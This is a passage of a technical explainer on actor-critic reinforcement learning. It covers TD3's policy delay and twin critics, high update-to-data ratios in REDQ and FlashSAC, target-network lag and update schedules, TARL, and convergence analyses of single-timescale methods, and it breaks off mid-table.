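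Using the lower of two critics' scores counters overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and a critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the action that looks better gets an average score of 0.5. If a second critic with independent errors also scores that action and the algorithm keeps the lower score, the average falls to −0.25. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation because the actor avoids actions with low scores, so these errors tend not to spread.

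Policy updates are delayed because the actor and critic can amplify each other's errors. An inaccurate critic pushes the actor towards bad actions, which the critic may then overrate and reinforce. Bootstrapping makes this worse by accumulating the residual error δ left by each fit. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the critic estimates the discounted sum of (r − δ) instead of r. With γ = 0.99, a constant residual of 0.1 can shift the estimate by 10.

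They therefore proposed holding the actor back until the critic's error is as small as possible. TD3 does not measure that error and instead updates the actor once every d critic updates. In the one-weight example, this gives a lag of about v × a/(d × b), the same as if the policy's learning rate were d times smaller, so d = 2 roughly halves the lag. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a larger d to reduce errors further, but they judged that it would leave the actor with too few updates to learn, because TD3 trains its critics only once per environment step.

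### What happened without the delay

Fujimoto and colleagues removed each part of TD3 in turn, and also added single parts to a version of DDPG with TD3's networks and settings. The table gives average returns at the end of training, over 10 trials of 1 million steps each, for four simulated bodies that learn to move forward.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
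| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without the random shift | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| TD3 without the lower of two scores | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| DDPG with TD3's settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| The same DDPG with the delay | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |
| The same DDPG with the lower of two scores | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

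Removing the delay from TD3 cut the return by 27% on Hopper and 10% on Ant, but raised it slightly on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The spread between trials is not given for the ablation. In the main comparison, TD3's best scores had a standard deviation of about 1,000 on Ant and 540 on Walker2d, so only the drop on Hopper looks clearly larger than chance. The delay also saves computation.

Even the Hopper result may not be due to more frequent actor updates alone. Removing the delay also makes the target networks follow the critics twice as fast, and the ablation does not separate these two changes.

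Using a single critic's score in y lowered the return far more, to 850 on Ant, even though this version still had the delay and the target networks. Using the lower of two critics' scores in DDPG raised its return on Ant from 564 to 3,819, while adding only the delay raised it to 896.

A delay gives the critic more time to fit y but does not correct y. In the two-action example, a critic trained on a single score converges to a value that is 0.5 too high, however long the delay. Low returns alone do not prove that the actor exploited the critic's errors, but Fujimoto and colleagues also measured clear overestimation in DDPG and found that taking the lower of two scores greatly reduced it. The likely explanation for the Ant result is that the actor kept following overestimates despite a delay of two updates. Fujimoto and colleagues did not test longer delays.

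### Longer delays

Pal (2024), in *Estimating Reaction Barriers with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did test them. The task was to move a simulated system from one stable state to another across an energy landscape with two coordinates while keeping the energy along the path low. Pal added TD3's delay to soft actor-critic (SAC), a related algorithm whose actor chooses actions at random and earns a bonus for varying them. The returns are means and standard deviations over the last 100 training steps.

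| Critic updates per actor update | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,826 | 984 |
| 2 | 7,738 | 234 |
| 4 | 7,741 | 220 |
| 8 | 7,994 | 206 |
| 16 | 7,677 | 204 |
| 32 | 5,783 | 142 |

Most of the benefit came from increasing the critic updates per policy update from one to two. Pal preferred a delay of eight, which had the highest return and made the policy less variable early in training. But returns differ little across delays from 2 to 16. The study's other ablations list a return of 8,651 for what appear to be the same settings as the delay of eight, so returns may vary more between repeated runs than between these delays.

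At a delay of 32, the agent's return was more than a quarter below the best, though still higher than without any delay. Pal describes this as a failure to learn and says long delays cripple the actor's learning. Pal also delayed the target critics, which may have contributed. At this delay, with τ = 0.005, a target critic needs about 4,400 critic updates to move halfway to a new set of weights, so information about rewards spreads very slowly.

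A fixed delay takes no account of whether the critic is accurate yet. In 1997, Prokhorov and Wunsch proposed updating the actor only when the critic was accurate enough. As Parisi, Tangkaratt and colleagues (2018), in *TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods*, point out, this can stabilize the actor but may take many more samples. They let the actor update every time, but subtract a penalty from its objective:

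average of Q(s, a) − η × average of (y − Q(s, a))²

The second average measures how far the critic's estimates are from their training targets, and η sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages policies for which the critic is inconsistent. In a small problem with a linear critic whose features were not compatible with the policy, 3 of 10 runs failed without the penalty, and all 10 converged with it. However, a low penalty does not guarantee an accurate critic, because an estimate can match its target when both are wrong.

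### Twenty critic updates per step

Extra critic updates can put the critic ahead without reducing the number of actor updates. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard algorithms that learn from a replay buffer limit the update-to-data ratio to 1 to avoid overfitting, but recent ones often use about 20. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) believed their *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (REDQ) was the first successful model-free algorithm to use a high ratio with continuous actions.

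REDQ builds on SAC but has 10 critics. At each environment step, it updates all of them 20 times and the actor once. For each critic update, it picks two critics at random and uses the lower of their target values to compute the training target y. The actor's update raises the average score that all 10 critics give its actions.

REDQ reached a return of 5,000 on Ant after 153,000 environment steps, compared with 771,000 for SAC, and on the harder Humanoid task after 255,000 steps, compared with 945,000. To do this, it made 200 critic-network updates per environment step, while SAC made two.

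The high ratio alone does not explain this. On Ant, SAC improved slightly when Chen and colleagues raised its ratio from 1 to 5 or 10, but became much worse at 20. To find out why, they ran the current policy from random starting states and compared the critic's estimates with the actual returns. This comparison comes closer to measuring tracking error than the TTUR experiments or TD3's ablation did, although it also includes errors unrelated to changes in the policy.

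As SAC's ratio rose, its average error became larger and less stable, and its errors varied more across actions. This variation matters more than the average error, because an equal error in every value leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. In REDQ, the errors stayed small and nearly uniform at every ratio from 1 to 20.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the actor should receive the extra updates:

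| Setting | Critic updates per environment step | Actor updates per environment step | Update ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TD3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| SAC or REDQ at 20, no delay | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| SAC or REDQ at 20, with delay | 20 | 1 | 20 |

SAC did better with the delay on all four tasks. REDQ did better with it on Hopper and Humanoid, but slightly worse on Walker2d and Ant. Delaying the actor therefore helps most when nothing else controls the critic's errors. When an ensemble controls them, more actor updates can sometimes help.

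### Why a more trained critic can be less accurate

Extra updates make the critic fit its training targets better, but it can still become less accurate for the current policy, for two reasons. The critic trains on a replay buffer of transitions collected by older versions of the actor. Its targets also include its own estimates for actions the current actor would take, and the buffer may contain few or no examples of those actions.

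Suppose the buffer holds one transition with a reward of 0, which leads to a state where the actor now prefers an action it has never tried. Both actions have a true value of 0. The critic has a single weight w and no target network, and it estimates the value of the stored action as w and the untried one as 1.1w. With a discount factor of 0.99, fitting the stored action's estimate to its target sets w to 0.99 × 1.1w, or 1.089w.

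If w starts at 1, one update per environment step raises the error to about 1.09 before any new experience arrives, and twenty updates raise it to about 5.5. When the actor tries the action, it will receive no reward, and that result can correct the critic. Until then, every update fits the stored data to its target exactly and makes the critic less accurate. A target network would slow this growth but not stop it.

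In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the same process in robot control, where errors at states and actions with little data compound from one update to the next. The problem grows with the number of possible states and actions, because the buffer covers a smaller share of them. It is most severe at the start of training. Chen and colleagues found that SAC could diverge completely if the 20 updates per step began with very little data, so they collected 5,000 random steps before starting the updates.

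The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes a "primacy bias", in which a network overfits its early experience, and notes that high update-to-data ratios make it worse. According to *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025), this overfitting can prevent an agent from learning anything later in the run.

### Resets, ensembles and normalization

The bluntest remedy is to reset some or all of a network's weights to random values at intervals and retrain them from the replay buffer, which by then holds more varied data. This removes what the network learned from its first few thousand steps but keeps the experience. The survey reports that resets improve performance at high ratios, both on Atari games and in continuous control. However, *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* argues that repeatedly learning from scratch wastes computation, and adds that researchers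 do not fully understand why resets work so well.

Ensembles address the errors in y. Chen and colleagues proved that, in a tabular version of REDQ, the average error after an update depends on the number of critics in the minimum but not on the size of the whole ensemble. Taking the minimum over more critics moves the average from overestimation towards underestimation. On Ant, using too many made the estimates so low that learning suffered. A larger ensemble makes the average of the critics less noisy.

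Training ten critics takes a lot of computation, however. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces most of them with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Each pass through a critic then gives a slightly different estimate, so a small ensemble can partly substitute for a large one.

Normalization limits how extreme the critic's estimates can get for unfamiliar actions. In the one-weight critic, the error grew because the untried action's feature was 1.1 times as large as the stored action's. If normalization gave both features the same size, each update would multiply the error by 0.99 instead of 1.089, so the error would shrink. This isn't guaranteed in a real critic with many features, but the method has worked at high ratios. The survey describes one version that scales the critic's features to a fixed length and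 lets SAC run at a ratio of up to 32.

These methods resemble the usual defences against overfitting. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, unlike in ordinary supervised learning, the replay data come from a different distribution and the targets depend on the critic itself. Making the network larger generally helps in supervised learning but often makes a critic worse.

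A more accurate critic does not always produce a better policy. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) studied agents whose actor networks were much smaller than usual, which led their critics to underestimate values. It tested layer normalization, spectral normalization, two penalties on the weights, and resets of the critic's output layer every 50,000 steps. Many of these reduced the underestimation but did little for performance, which suggests that the critic's errors were not the main obstacle in that setting.

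### Fewer updates, or as many as the critic needs

Some recent work moves away from high ratios of updates to new data. Kim and colleagues' FlashSAC makes only two updates for every 1,024 new transitions. It compensates with larger batches, higher learning rates and networks of 2.5 million weights, about 5 to 12 times the usual size. To keep such large critics stable, it bounds the size of their weights, features and gradients.

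REDQ reuses stored data far more than FlashSAC does. It draws 256 stored transitions per update, or 5,120 for each new transition collected. FlashSAC draws 2,048 per update, but only four for each new transition.

In more than 60 tasks across 10 simulators, FlashSAC beat strong earlier methods on both final performance and training time, with the largest gains on robots with many joints. This is consistent with REDQ's results, because Chen and colleagues wanted to learn from as few environment steps as possible, whereas Kim and colleagues ran 1,024 simulations in parallel and wanted to save time. When new experience arrives this quickly, it can correct the critic's errors before many updates have spread them. FlashSAC also changes the networks, the buffer and the exploration method, so its overall results do not isolate the effect of making fewer updates.

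In *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) base the number of critic updates on the critic's error, much as Prokhorov and Wunsch had proposed. At each environment step, their method trains the critic until its mean squared error on a batch falls below 0.001 or it has made 100 updates, and then updates the actor. They compared this rule with fixed ratios of critic to actor updates as part of a study of more than 33,000 runs, in which the agent tuned the controller of a simulated pump from a drinking-water plant.

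The worst fixed setting gave the critic one update per step and the actor ten. With a Gaussian policy, which draws actions from a bell curve, results varied about 11 times as much between runs as under the adaptive rule. With a beta policy, which keeps actions within the allowed range, they varied five times as much. Fixed ratios of 10 or 100 critic updates came much closer to the adaptive rule, but an engineer would have to know or search for the right number.

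More actor updates sometimes helped. When Shah and colleagues raised them from 1 to 30 per step under the adaptive rule, beta policies earned more reward and varied less between runs. Gaussian policies gained little, and their variability roughly doubled with two algorithms and quadrupled with SAC. When the critic's learning rate was high, raising a Gaussian actor's learning rate made performance collapse, while increasing its number of updates by the same factor was safer.

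The pump task is much simpler than ordinary reinforcement learning. Each action earns its reward immediately and does not affect later ones, so its true value does not depend on the policy. The critic therefore has a fixed optimum and no bootstrapped targets. It only has to be accurate for the actions the actor currently favours, which makes it more like a reward model than like TD3's critic. The results show that a more accurate critic makes training more reliable, but they do not test how well a critic tracks a changing policy.

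Shah and colleagues expect the adaptive rule to help in the general case too, but they caution that it would then monitor the gap between the critic's estimate and a bootstrapped target. This gap can be small even when the critic's value estimate is badly wrong.

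## The case for lag in target networks

Bootstrapping puts errors into the critic's training values that extra critic updates do not correct. Target networks address these errors by computing the values from estimates that are deliberately kept out of date.

### The loop that a target network slows

Suppose the critic overestimates the value of one action in state s′ by 10, and the actor chooses that action. The training target y for any transition into s′ includes γ times the critic's estimate, so with γ = 0.99, y is 9.9 too high. The next update then raises the estimates for the states just before s′. Because the same weights produce all of these estimates and consecutive states tend to be similar, the update usually raises the estimate in s′ too, which makes the next y even higher.

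The actor makes this worse by moving towards actions that the critic overrates. Fujimoto and colleagues proved a version of this by comparing two small updates of equal size from the same policy, one along the critic's gradient and the other along the gradient of the true value. The critic scores the first resulting policy higher, but the second has the higher true value. If the critic does not underrate the second policy on average, it cannot underrate the first, and will usually overrate it. Each error may be tiny, but the overrated action then helps to set y for the next round.

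A target network delays this feedback. With τ = 0.005 and one target update per critic update, the copy takes on 0.5% of a lasting change to the critic's weights after one update and about 39% after 100. Meanwhile, the critic trains towards steadier values, and new experience can correct the error before most of it reaches y. The target actor delays the effect of policy changes in the same way. Lillicrap and colleagues needed copies of both the actor and the critic to train the critic consistently without divergence, and they found that learning without target networks was very poor in many of their environments.

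### Copying at intervals or a little at a time

DQN has no separate actor. Its policy is to take whichever action the critic scores highest, so the policy changes as soon as the critic does. The training value is

y = r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′; w⁻) over all actions a′

and every K updates the copy is replaced whole:

w⁻ ← w

The best K varies widely between tasks. In *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking*, Lee, Park and Lee (2025) tried several values on small control problems and found that the best was 10 updates for balancing a pole on a cart, 50 for swinging up a two-link arm and 500 for swinging up a pendulum.

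DDPG's Polyak averaging, w⁻ ← τw + (1 − τ)w⁻, replaces the interval with a fraction. Applying the formula repeatedly shows what the copy contains:

w⁻ = τ × (current w) + τ(1 − τ) × (w one update ago) + τ(1 − τ)² × (w two updates ago) + …

The average age of these weights is about 1/τ updates, or 200 for τ = 0.005. This is longer than the 140 updates the copy takes to cover half the distance to new weights, because some contributions are much older. About 37% of the total comes from weights more than 200 updates old. A periodic copy also has an average age of 200 updates when K is 400, since its age rises from 0 to 400 and then drops back. Because TD3 moves its copies half as often, their average age is about 400 critic updates. With DDPG's τ of 0.001 the average age is 1,000 updates, and with the 0.0001 that Hausknecht and Stone used it is 10,000.

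Lee and colleagues also tried training the target network by gradient descent to predict the critic's current outputs, instead of copying weights. On average this performed about as well as DQN with a tuned copying interval and was slightly less sensitive to its settings. It often learned faster at first, but then its performance frequently collapsed. Lee and colleagues suspect the target network's updates overshot.

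### A fixed policy and a learning policy on Hopper

Errors can grow inside the critic alone or through the actor as well. Fujimoto and colleagues tested these two possibilities separately on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one set of runs the policy stayed fixed, and in the other it kept learning from the current critic. In both sets, they trained critics with τ set to 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and plotted the critics' average value estimates. At τ = 1 the copy always equals the current network, so there is effectively no target network.

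With the fixed policy, removing the target network made the estimates more volatile, but they converged similarly at every τ. With the learning policy, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge wildly. The critic bootstrapped in both sets of runs, so bootstrapping alone was not enough to cause divergence on this task. The divergence came from feedback between the policy and the critic as both learned.

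This result also led Fujimoto and colleagues to add TD3's policy delay, which limits how quickly the actor moves towards the critic's errors.

The test covers one task and reports estimated values, not the returns the policies earned. It also doesn't show that fixing the policy always prevents divergence. The one-weight critic in the previous section diverged even though its policy never changed, because the policy preferred an action missing from the data. On Hopper, the fixed policy's data probably covered its own actions well enough to prevent this. A learning actor keeps moving towards new actions, for which the critic has less data.

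### How far the critic falls behind

A target network also slows learning, and a simple model shows how large this cost can be.

Suppose an environment has only one state, and the policy earns a reward r at every step. As the policy changes, r rises by a small constant amount v per update. If the policy stopped changing now, its value would be r/(1 − γ), which is the score a perfect critic would give it. That score rises by g = v/(1 − γ) per update. The real critic stores one number, w, and its target network stores another, w⁻. Each round makes two changes, both calculated from the numbers at the start of the round:

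w ← w + b(y − w), where y = r + γw⁻

w⁻ ← w⁻ + τ(w − w⁻)

The critic's step size b is the fraction of the gap to y that it closes in one update. After enough updates, y, w and w⁻ all rise by g per update and stay a constant distance apart. For w to rise by g, b(y − w) must equal g, so y is g/b above w. For w⁻ to rise by g, τ(w − w⁻) must equal g, so w⁻ is g/τ below w. Putting both into y = r + γw⁻ gives

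w + g/b = r + γ(w − g/τ)

w = r/(1 − γ) − g × (1/b + γ/τ)/(1 − γ)

The first term is the correct value, and the second is the tracking error. Since the correct value rises by g per update, the critic trails it by

lag = (1/b + γ/τ)/(1 − γ) updates

Without a target network, y uses w itself and the γ/τ term disappears, so with γ = 0.99 and b = 0.1 the lag is 10/0.01 = 1,000 updates. A target network with τ = 0.005 raises it to (10 + 198)/0.01 = 20,800 updates. Moving the copy after the critic's update, instead of at the same time, shortens this lag by only 99 updates. The table applies the model to the settings used in practice, with the same γ and b.

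| Target network | Average age of the copy, in critic updates | Critic's lag in the model, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| τ = 0.005, moved at every update | 200 | 20,800 |
| τ = 0.005, moved at every second update (TD3) | 400 | About 40,600 |
| τ = 0.001 (DDPG) | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| τ = 0.0001 (Hausknecht and Stone) | 10,000 | 991,000 |

The lag is much longer than the copy's age because a change in reward has to pass through the copy many times. The critic learns the new immediate reward within about 10 updates, but it can account for the change one step further ahead only after the copy includes its previous revision. With γ = 0.99, rewards about 100 steps ahead still matter, so these delays add up to roughly 100 times the delay of a single pass.

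Suppose r rises from 0 to 1 over 100,000 updates, so the correct value at the end is 100. A critic without a target network would estimate about 99, and one with a target network at τ = 0.005 would estimate about 79. TD3's lag of 40,600 updates would be about 4% of the million steps in its standard runs.

The error in real critics may be smaller than these figures, for three reasons. When the policy is improving, a lagging critic underestimates values, and underestimates are less likely to spread than overestimates. The lag also affects comparisons between actions less than it affects the overall level. If two actions lead to the same next state, their values differ only by the difference in their immediate rewards, which the critic learns at speed b, whatever the value of τ. Finally, the error is proportional to how fast the policy's value is changing. In the model, if the policy settles,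 the remaining gap halves about every 15,000 updates, so the lag only delays the right answer.

The model also has no noise and no actions whose values are overestimated, so it shows only the drawback of a target network. On Hopper, the critic's estimates diverged when the lag was too small, which is much worse than trailing by a fifth.

### How long to keep each copy

The best copying interval may change during training. In *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) studied this for tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each state and action. They treat training with a periodic copy as two nested loops. The inner loop keeps the copy fixed while the learner makes K updates towards training values computed from it. The outer loop then replaces the copy and starts the inner loop again.

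If the inner loop ran long enough to average out all the noise, each new copy would be an exact improvement on the last, and the largest error in the table would shrink by at least a factor of γ. Stopping earlier leaves some extra error. With E(n) for the largest error in the table at the start of period n, and η(n) for the average error that the inner loop leaves, Weissmann and colleagues prove that, on average,

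E(n+1) ≤ γE(n) + η(n)

If η stays constant, this bound levels off at η/(1 − γ), or 100η when γ = 0.99. A longer period K lowers this limit because η shrinks roughly as 1/√K. Halving the limit therefore requires periods four times as long, which allows fewer copies for the same amount of training.

A constant interval is inefficient because accuracy matters more late in training. Early on, E(n) is large, and even a rough copy is a big improvement. Later periods also shrink any error made early, whereas an error in the last period remains in the final result. Weissmann and colleagues minimize the total number of updates needed for a given final accuracy. If there are N periods, numbered from 0, and the bound shrinks by a factor μ in each, the error from period j contributes in proportion to μ^(N−1−j)/√K(j). The schedule with the fewest updates makes K(j) proportional to μ^(2(N−1−j)/3), so each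 period is longer than the one before by the same percentage.

Their theorem uses μ = (1 + γ)/2. With γ = 0.99, each period is about 0.33% longer than the last, so the periods double in length about every 207 copies. (Their paper calls K the "target update frequency", so a higher "frequency" means less frequent copying.) Compared with the best constant interval, the growing schedule removes a factor of log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) from the number of samples needed to reach accuracy ε. The theoretical gain is modest because a logarithm grows slowly.

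The gain was easier to see in the experiments. On a small grid world with 52 state-action pairs, Weissmann and colleagues compared the growing schedule with constant intervals of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 updates, running each with 50 random seeds. With short constant intervals, the agent learned quickly but stopped improving, while with long ones it kept improving slowly. With the growing schedule, it learned quickly at first and didn't level off. They also trained DQN to land a simulated spacecraft, using plain gradient descent instead of the usual Adam optimizer to stay close to the theory. Growing intervals helped when the starting interval was short and did no harm when it was long.

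When Weissmann and colleagues removed the target network, ordinary Q-learning with a large constant step size failed because it heavily overestimated values early in training. They therefore suggest that a well-chosen interval between target updates also reduces overestimation, by averaging out noise before the highest estimate is used to compute the next training target.

The growing schedule fits the drift model too. An old copy causes the most error when the policy's value is changing quickly, usually early in training. Later the policy changes less, so the copy's age matters less and noise becomes the main source of error. But the proof covers only tabular methods, and it assumes that every action in every state keeps a minimum chance of being tried. It also measures distance from the best policy's values, not how closely a critic follows a separate actor.

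Weissmann and colleagues also propose replacing the copy as soon as the inner loop is accurate enough, instead of after a set number of updates. Shah and colleagues used a similar rule to decide when to update the actor on the pump task. The only evidence so far for accuracy-triggered copying is an initial grid-world experiment.

### Whether learning converges, and to what

Tabular Q-learning with a suitable step size converges even without a target network. Function approximation removes that guarantee, because an update to one state also changes the estimates for others. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives conditions under which a target network restores convergence when the critic is a weighted sum of fixed features.

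A critic with one weight and a fixed policy shows how this works. Suppose the copy's weight differs from the solution by an error e. If the critic fitted the training values from this copy completely, its own error would be f × e, where the factor f depends on the features and the data. Each update closes a fraction b of the remaining gap between the critic and this complete fit. After K updates, (1 − b)^K of the original gap is left, so the new copy's error is

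[f + (1 − b)^K × (1 − f)] × e

With K = 1, this is ordinary learning without a target network. As K grows, the second term vanishes (for any b between 0 and 2) and the multiplier approaches f. Learning converges if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. Either choice of K can be the one that works:

| f | b | Multiplier per update with no target network | Multiplier per period with a very long period |
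|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95, converges | 0.5, converges |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.25, diverges | −0.5, converges |
| −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.75, converges | −1.5, diverges |
| 1.089 | 0.1 | 1.009, diverges | 1.089, diverges |

In the second row, the step size is large enough to overshoot, and the overshoot grows when the training values change with every update. Holding those values fixed lets the critic settle. In the third row, a complete fit overshoots the solution by too much, so small steps towards frequently refreshed values are safer.

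The last row uses the factor from the untried-action example in the previous section, where a target network only slows the divergence. Over 100 updates, the error grows by about 9% if the copy changes once, and more than doubles without a target network. The delay helps only if new data arrive in time to change f.

With many weights, f becomes a matrix, with a different matrix for each policy that the highest-scoring actions can form. Lee's test requires the error to shrink under every possible sequence of these matrices. If complete fitting passes the test and the step size is below a stated limit, training converges for every sufficiently long copying interval and every sufficiently small τ above zero. If ordinary Q-learning passes, training with K = 1 converges. Intervals between these extremes can fail even when both extremes pass. Failing the test does not prove that a particular run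 diverges, because training may never produce the worst sequence. *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (June 2026) extends this kind of analysis from fixed intervals to a geometric average over intervals.

Lee also works out the rates for a table without noise, where each period of K updates multiplies the error by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)^K for a step size α. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the error halves about every 690 updates without a target network and about every 6,900 with K = 100. The target network only slows learning here, because learning is already stable and there is no noise to average out. Weissmann and colleagues found a benefit in tables because their learner had noisy samples.

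A target network can determine whether learning converges without changing the solution. Learning stops only when the critic matches its training values and the target network has stopped changing. The target network is then identical to the critic, so the training values are the same as they would be without a target network. Lee proves that ordinary Q-learning and complete fitting have the same set of solutions in the linear case.

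The shared solution may still be wrong. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that training a linear critic to completion between target-network copies is equivalent to repeatedly fitting a new value function to targets computed from the old one. If this process converges but the critic's features can't represent the correct values, the result is an approximation, and changing the copying interval can't remove the remaining error. The process may not converge if the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated.

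The claim that the solution stays the same is weaker for neural networks. Kang notes that each fit can have several local minima, so the result may depend on the path of training. Lee's analysis also assumes a fixed distribution of states and actions, but in TD3 or DDPG the critic influences the actor, which collects the data that the critic learns from next. A target network that prevents early divergence can therefore lead to a different final policy, even though it adds no new solutions for any fixed set of data.

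### Training where the old and new estimates agree

K or τ sets the same lag for every transition. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (TARL; Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) describes the choice of lag as a trade-off between stability and recency, and tries to ease it one transition at a time. The method still takes its training values from the target network, but uses the current network to choose which transitions to train on.

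For each transition, TARL calculates two errors. The error δ_old is the change in the estimate that the target network's training value calls for, and δ_new is the change that would be needed if the current network supplied the training value. The transition scores 1 if both errors have the same sign and δ_old is no larger than δ_new. Otherwise the score is

|δ_new| / (|δ_new| + |δ_new − δ_old|)

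If the old value implies an increase of 1 and the new one an increase of 2, the score is 1, because the update is smaller than the new value implies but in the right direction. If the old value implies an increase of 2 and the new one an increase of 1, the score is 0.5. If the old value implies a decrease of 1 and the new one an increase of 1, the score is about 0.33. TARL normally draws twice as many transitions as it needs and trains on the half with the highest scores.

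The reasoning is that the target network will soon be replaced by something close to the current network, which would undo any update that conflicts with the current network. In four simplified Atari games, Pleiss and colleagues found that the current network was closer to the next target network than the old target network was in 97.8% of snapshots. This is expected because the current network becomes the next target network, but it confirms that the current network usually gets there without large detours.

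The main results cover two algorithms. The score for a whole run is the normalized area under the learning curve, which is 0 for an agent that never beats random play and 1 for one that reaches its peak immediately.

| Test | Score without TARL | Score with TARL | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN, 10 Atari games | 0.174 | 0.323 | 3.3% |
| SAC, 6 continuous control tasks | 0.640 | 0.705 | 17.8% |

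On Atari, TARL raised the peak score in eight of the ten games, with a median gain of 38%. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 99%. Doubling the batch size without selecting transitions gave results similar to ordinary Double DQN, so the gain didn't come from processing more data. SAC, which updates its targets by Polyak averaging, gained less from TARL. It learned faster on five of the six tasks and did slightly worse on Walker2d.

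Pleiss and colleagues also tested staleness in the simplified Atari games by copying the network a tenth as often. DQN's score fell from 0.292 to 0.226, while the score of DQN with TARL barely changed, from 0.420 to 0.411. This supports the claim that selecting transitions makes an old copy less harmful. But TARL gained 0.128 at the normal interval, about twice what DQN lost from the tenfold increase, so it may also help in other ways, such as by filtering out noisy updates. The choice of filter matters, since selecting the transitions with the lowest agreement cut DQN's score by 72%, and selecting those with the largest errors cut it by 74%.

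Selecting transitions this way also makes the training data unrepresentative, and Pleiss and colleagues don't guarantee that this is harmless. Periodic copying makes the two networks identical at each copy, so every transition briefly scores 1 and is equally likely to be selected, whereas Polyak averaging has no such reset.

The current and target networks can share the same error because one is an older version of the other, so their agreement does not show that either is right. Fujimoto and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to reduce overestimation by having the target critic score the current actor's choices. The policy changed so slowly that the current and target networks were too similar for this to help much. TD3 therefore relies on its second critic to reduce overestimation, and uses its target networks only to slow the feedback.

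## The case for equal or reversed speeds

Updating the policy more slowly than the critic and computing the critic's targets from a lagged copy both slow learning, and several groups have argued that neither is necessary. Some have proved that the ratio of the critic's step size to the policy's does not have to grow during training. Others have made the critic learn more slowly than the policy, or trained deep critics without a target network.

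### When the critic's lead stops growing

In single-timescale actor-critic methods, the actor's learning rate is a constant multiple c of the critic's, and c does not have to be 1. A critic whose learning rate stays ten times its actor's still fits the definition, whereas Borkar's theorem requires the ratio of the critic's rate to the actor's to grow without limit.

The usual point of comparison is a growing lead, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) analyzed in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*. Their algorithm updates both learners once per transition, using the quantity

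δ = r − η + V(s′) − V(s)

Here V is a linear critic that scores states, and η is a running estimate of the average reward per step. A positive δ means the step went better than the critic predicted, so the critic raises V(s) and the actor makes the action more likely. V(s′) comes from the current critic, so there is no target network.

Wu and colleagues asked how many transitions the algorithm needs to find a policy where the squared size of the performance gradient is below ε. Suppose the actor's rate shrinks like 1/t^σ and the critic's like 1/t^ν. If the critic can represent the true values, their bound on the squared gradient is proportional to the following sum, apart from logarithms:

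1/t^(1−σ) + 1/t^ν + 1/t^(2(σ−ν))

The first term is large when the actor moves too slowly to make progress. The second comes from noise in the critic, and the third from the critic's lag behind the moving policy. The bound shrinks fastest when the three exponents are equal, which gives σ = 3/5 and ν = 2/5. It then shrinks like 1/t^(2/5), so reaching ε takes on the order of ε^(−2.5) transitions. If both learning rates start equal, the critic's is about 16 times the actor's after a million updates.

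If the two rates shrink together, σ equals ν and the third term never shrinks, so the bound guarantees nothing. But this is a weakness of the proof, which covers the worst case, where every policy update is as large as the algorithm permits. In the one-weight example, the lag was v × a/b, and later proofs use the fact that v falls as the policy approaches a solution.

### Bounding both errors together

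Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2022), in *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic*, start from two dependencies. If the critic's error is small, the actor is doing ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a small disturbance, so its gradient becomes small. If the gradient is small, the policy barely changes, so the critic can catch up. Each statement relies on the other's conclusion, so neither is a proof on its own. The small-gain theorem, a tool from control theory, gives a condition under which the two together imply that the critic's error and the gradient both shrink.

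A simplified version shows how. Let Z be the typical size of the critic's error and G the typical size of the true policy gradient. For some constants p and q, and noise terms n₁ and n₂ that shrink as the run gets longer:

G ≤ n₁ + qZ

Z ≤ n₂ + cp(G + qZ)

The second line contains G + qZ because the actor follows the critic's scores and not the true gradient. It can be close to a solution and still move a long way if those scores are wrong, which Olshevsky and Gharesifard identify as the main difficulty. Putting the first line into the second gives

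Z ≤ (n₂ + cp n₁) / (1 − 2cpq)

as long as 2cpq is less than 1. With p = 2, q = 1 and c = 0.1, the denominator is 0.6, so the feedback between the learners amplifies the noise by about two thirds. As the noise terms shrink, so do Z and G, and neither has to reach zero first. With c = 0.25 the denominator is zero, and the argument sets no limit on either error.

Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, extended the approach to three linked errors by adding the error in the average-reward estimate η. In both analyses the number of samples grows like ε^(−2):

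| Analysis | Actor's rate | Critic's rate | Problem | Samples | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Proportional to 1/t^(3/5) | Proportional to 1/t^(2/5) | Average reward | One continuous trajectory | ε^(−2.5), apart from logarithms |
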